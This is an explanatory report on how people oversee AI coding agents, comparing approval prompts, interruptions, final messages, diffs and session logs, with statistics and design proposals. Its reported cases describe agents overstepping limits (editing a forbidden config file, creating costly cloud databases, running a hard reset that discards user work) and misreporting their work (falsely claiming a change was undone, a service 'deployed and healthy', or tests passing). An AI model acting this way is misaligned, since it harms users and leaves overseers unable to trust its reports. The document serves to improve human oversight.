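| Harmful command that succeeds | Yes, before the harm | Rarely | Only if the agent mentions it | Yes, afterwards | Only if it changed project files |
| Misread request | Sometimes | Yes, if the user is watching | Often | Yes, with effort | Often |
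| Wrong code | Rarely | Rarely | No | Only if a test failed | Sometimes |
| Work left undone | No | Rarely | Only if the agent admits it | Yes, if the reader notices the gap | Rarely |
| False claim of success | No | No | Not from the message alone | Often | Sometimes |

### Approving calls before they run

Of the five checks, only approval can reliably stop an irreversible command before it takes effect. It also works well for enforcing explicit constraints, because a user who has told the agent to leave a file alone can refuse the edit.

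Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected cases of coding agents causing harm during ordinary work. They screened 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 coding models and tools, confirmed 547 safety failures by hand, and rated 326 of them high or critical in severity. People rarely report sessions that go well, so these figures show how severe the reported failures were, not how often agents cause harm.

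In one case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live web service without changing any existing code. The agent edited a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. An approval prompt for that edit would have shown the file's name.

In another, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud resources for a small development dataset. It chose a database costing $375 a month, created duplicates of other services and gave no warning. The developer noticed six months later, when a bill arrived for $2,400 instead of about $30. To stop this at the approval stage, the developer would have had to recognise an expensive price tier in a command that otherwise looked normal.

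Approval prompts also appear only for actions the agent proposes, so the user sees no prompt if the agent skips the tests. Harnesses don't normally require approval of the final message either, so a false claim in it reaches the user directly.

The number of prompts is also a problem. With Copilot's mix of actions, Claude Code's manual mode would produce about 41 prompts per 100 calls, one for each command or edit. Irreversible commands are much rarer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched 355,942 tool calls for patterns such as forced pushes (which overwrite a shared copy of the project's history), hard resets (which discard uncommitted changes) and recursive deletes (which remove a folder and everything in it), and found 1,148, or 0.3% of calls. At these rates, a user would answer roughly 130 prompts for each such command.

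The 0.3% is only a rough guide to harm, because the pattern includes harmless actions, such as deleting a folder of temporary build files, and excludes some that could do harm, such as creating an expensive database.

Willison argues that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate could mean that users click without reading or that most of the calls were harmless.

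The alternative to constant approval is Claude Code's auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its classifier checks for potentially destructive actions, such as deleting many files. Willison prefers auto mode to constant approval, but points out that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases he discusses. The classifier would also normally let an agent act on a misread request, since adding the wrong feature is not destructive.

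### Interrupting the agent

A user who no longer approves each call can still watch the agent and step in. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns for users with around 10 sessions to about 9% for more experienced users.

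Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy that makes supervision better targeted. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

The same figures also fit a less reassuring explanation, that experienced users supervise less. In a session without approval prompts, the user gives up the chance to refuse each command before it runs. Experienced users interrupt four more turns in every hundred, but about 91% of their turns still end without an interruption. Anthropic suggests that some of this increase may come from experienced users attempting harder tasks, which need more human input.

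A simple calculation shows how much the change of strategy would have to explain. Let *m* be the interruption rate in sessions with approval prompts and *a* the rate in sessions without them. If those rates did not depend on experience, and if sessions of both kinds had equally many turns, then:

0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5%

0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9%

The solution is *m* = 1% and *a* = 21%, which means users would have to interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with approval prompts and 21% in sessions without them. Anthropic doesn't publish separate rates for the two kinds of session, so nobody outside the company can check this. A smaller gap would mean that experienced users also interrupt more for other reasons, such as harder tasks.

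Data from Anthropic's staff provide some evidence for the optimistic reading. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the models and the product also improved over those months. The figures can't show whether closer supervision would have improved or worsened the results.

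Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some new users may have kept the prompts only because they had not changed the setting. In the terminal, it now usually starts in a mode that relies on the classifier, so the shares today are probably different.

Only some interruptions correct the agent. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions and found that in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had enough help (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%). If these shares hold at every level of experience, experienced users interrupt to correct the agent in about 3% of their turns.

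Interrupting an agent works best when its mistake is long and visible, such as a retry loop. It rarely stops a harmful command, since a typical tool call finishes in a fraction of a second. A user who waits for an error message will also interrupt late, because the decisive mistake in a failed run tends to happen early and become visible several steps later. A user who knows what the agent should be doing may notice the mistake sooner, for example when the agent opens files from the wrong part of the project.

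The agent can also stop to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The September version of SWE-chat showed the reverse for Claude Code, but it covers different users and a different period, so neither result refutes the other.

Anthropic advises policymakers not to require human approval for every action, arguing that this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It recommends asking instead whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits from fewer prompts, but the ratio of 130 prompts to one irreversible command supports part of its argument. The evidence for relying on monitoring and intervention is weaker, because the study measured how often users interrupted, not how much harm they prevented.

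### Reading the final message

Reading the agent's final message takes the least effort of any check but also covers the least, since the message mentions on average only about one action in eleven. It is still a good way to catch a misread request. For example, a developer who wanted numbered pages will notice the mistake if the agent reports that it added infinite scrolling.

A false claim about an outcome is harder to catch than a false claim about an action. In the reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, 62.7% of claims described an action, 32.0% described an outcome and 5.3% described something the agent had not done. A reader can check "I edited the login page" by finding the edit in the log, but checking "the bug is fixed" requires finding a test of the fix, which the agent may not have run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces mark every outcome claim for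 which the log contains no such test.

In their study of work reports, Yang and colleagues propose questions to ask before accepting an agent's claims. They suggest asking which conditions the agent tested if it says the work is complete, and which version of the software the result applies to if it cites a test result.

In one session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but its output showed an older commit, and the build containing the fix had not started. A reader who asked which commit was running would have found the problem.

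Agents can make their claims easier to check by showing the evidence beside them. One agent ran a tool that checks code for style problems and kept only one line of the output, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean". The line confirmed that the tool had run but did not rule out problems, and a later check found a formatting error.

Some of an agent's claims take only seconds to check. In the web service case described by Al Hasan and Biswas, the developer objected to the changed configuration file, and the agent said it had undone the change and that a comparison with the previous version showed no differences, but the change was still there. The developer could have found the false claim by running `git diff`, which lists the uncommitted changes in a project.

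### Reviewing the code change

A diff lists the changes made to a project's files, and it comes from the files themselves rather than from the agent's account of its work. A reviewer can use it to find edits to forbidden files, faulty logic, deleted test checks and features nobody requested.

A diff is less useful for finding work that the agent left undone, because it shows only the lines that changed. Yang and colleagues describe a task to replace text boxes with a dropdown menu. The agent updated one form and the server code behind it, the build passed, and the agent reported that all changes were in place. But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes. Every line in the diff could have been correct, and a reviewer would have had to open the page or know the code to notice the remaining text boxes.

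A diff also doesn't show damage outside the project's files. Tang and colleagues recorded where the damage was in the 1,372 episodes in which an agent harmed code or another part of the system.

| Location of the damage | Editors | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Code or the current task | 83.7% | 58.9% |
| Project state, such as a commit on the wrong branch | 12.7% | 31.0% |
| Environment or configuration | 2.0% | 2.3% |
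| Outside the project, such as a cloud service | 1.6% | 7.8% |

In terminal sessions, about 41% of the damaging episodes therefore fell outside the first row. A diff might reveal some of these, such as a changed configuration file, but not a deleted database. The 11 cases that were hard to reverse were even less visible, since only one affected code or the current task. That is too few cases for the exact proportion to mean much, but code review would probably have missed most of the worst harm.

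### Reviewing 100 calls

The session log contains more evidence than any other source, but few people read it all. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies in which participants found basic logs cumbersome for checking an agent's work. A redesigned interface raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. In another study they cite, interviews with 17 developers showed that people rely on spot checks. According to a later Anthropic study, Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which makes complete review even less practical.

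The choice of which calls to read therefore matters. Suppose a reviewer has 100 calls with Copilot's mix, or roughly 12 average turns:

- 52 read or search files
- 22 run commands or builds
- 19 edit files
- 7 do something else, such as update the agent's plan

At the failure rates that Liu and colleagues report, about six of the calls return an error, most likely five terminal commands and one build. In this invented session, the agent recovers from all six. The session also contains four problems that return no error:

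1. The agent reads an outdated design document and takes it for the current one.
2. It edits a file that the user had told it to leave alone.
3. It runs `git reset --hard` to undo one of its own changes, and this also discards the user's uncommitted work.
4. It reports that all tests pass, although its last test run came before its last edit.

| What the reviewer reads | Items to check | What the reviewer can find | What the reviewer misses |
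|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 100 | Problems 1, 2 and 3 | Problem 4, unless the reviewer also reads the final message |
| Calls that could change something | At most 48 | Problems 2 and 3 | Problem 1, and problem 4 without the final message |
| Failed calls | About 6 | None of the four | All four |
| Final message | About 9 calls mentioned | An unsupported claim that the tests pass | Probably problems 1 to 3, and the proof of problem 4 |

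The 9 calls in the last row come from SWE-chat, so the figure may differ for Copilot.

Reading the final message together with the 48 calls is probably the best option here, because it exposes three of the four problems with about half the effort of reading everything. The reviewer can establish problem 4 from the order of the edits and test runs, all of which are among the 48. This approach doesn't directly expose problem 1, because a successful read of the wrong document looks routine. That omission matters because many failed runs begin with this kind of mistaken belief. The reviewer might still catch it from the later edits if they know the current design well enough.

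How many calls a reviewer can skip depends on the harness. With Claude Code's mix of tools in TraceLab, a reviewer following the same rule could still have to read up to 79 of 100 calls. With Codex, the reviewer would have to read almost all 100 unless they sorted the shell commands by what they do.

### Why failed calls are a poor guide to harm

A command usually has to work to cause harm, so reviewing only failed calls can miss harmful actions, although failed calls are few and easy to find. The agent that created the expensive database and the one that pushed its work to the wrong repository both ran commands that succeeded.

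If irreversible commands failed as often as Copilot's terminal commands do, about 27% of the time, a list of failed calls would omit the 73% that took effect. Most of the irreversible commands on the list would have done nothing.

Some commands fail partway through. A script that updates a database, for example, may stop after changing half the records, which can be worse than finishing or never starting. A failed command that was meant to change something therefore deserves more attention than a failed search.

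Many failures are a normal part of the work, such as a test that reproduces a bug. A reviewer who reads only errors would spend much of their time on events that the agent expected or has already dealt with. A list of errors is more useful for finding the retry loops that use up time and money.

Counting all shell commands as one type causes a similar problem. `git branch` lists a project's branches, while `git branch -D old` deletes the branch named `old`. `find . -name "*.tmp"` lists temporary files, and adding `-delete` removes them. Sorting commands by program name would still group the listing and deleting versions together.

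For oversight, it is more useful to sort commands by how hard their effects are to undo. Some commands change nothing, and others change files that version history can restore. Uncommitted work and databases without a backup are harder to recover, and a message sent to a customer cannot be taken back. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API were irreversible in this last sense. The estimate covers many industries, relies on Claude's classifications and may include some simulated actions.

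### What a log has to record

Suppose an agent sends this as a single shell call:

`npm test | tail -5; git push`

The semicolon tells the shell to continue whatever happened before it, so the agent's code goes to the shared repository even if the tests fail. If the push works, a log that records only tool names and success would show one successful shell call. A useful log would break it up:

| Command | Exit code | Effect |
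|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | 1 | Three tests failed |
| `tail -5` | 0 | None |
| `git push` | 0 | Moved the shared branch `main` to a new commit |

Bash keeps the exit code of each program in a chain like the first two, so a harness could save these codes before the next command overwrites them. The log also has to include failed calls.

Recording effects takes more work. For files, the harness can compare the project before and after each call. This also covers commands such as `python3 fix.py`, whose text doesn't show what the script changes. For outside services, the log needs details that identify the result, such as the commit that a deployment is running or the name and price of a new database. With that record, the developer in the cloud case could have seen the $375 monthly charge on the first day.

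Logs that omit the state of the project already limit research. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 27% of the problems that users raised, and the share was close to half for faulty code and inaccurate self-reports. In many of these cases, the conversation shows that something went wrong, but explaining it requires seeing the state of the project. The researchers recommend adding project snapshots to the logs.

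A fuller log takes more storage and raises privacy problems, since commands can contain passwords and the names of private systems. A company could delete each command's text but keep its exit code and a label for its effect. Reviewers could still tell a harmless search from a forced push, but they could no longer check whether the label was right.

Software can also do part of the reading. A simple rule could flag any claim that tests pass if the log contains no successful test run after the last edit. Language models can check a wider range of claims, though not reliably. In the test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra missed some unfaithful claims, and about one in five of its flags was wrong. With their specialised version, about one in 11 flags was still wrong.

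Comparing logs from several sessions is also useful because misalignment tends to recur. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with at least one episode of misalignment, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Operational errors, such as a wrong path or a command unsuited to the machine, were the most persistent type. An overseer who sees the same error in several logs can often remove the cause, for example by adding the correct test command to the project's instructions for the agent.
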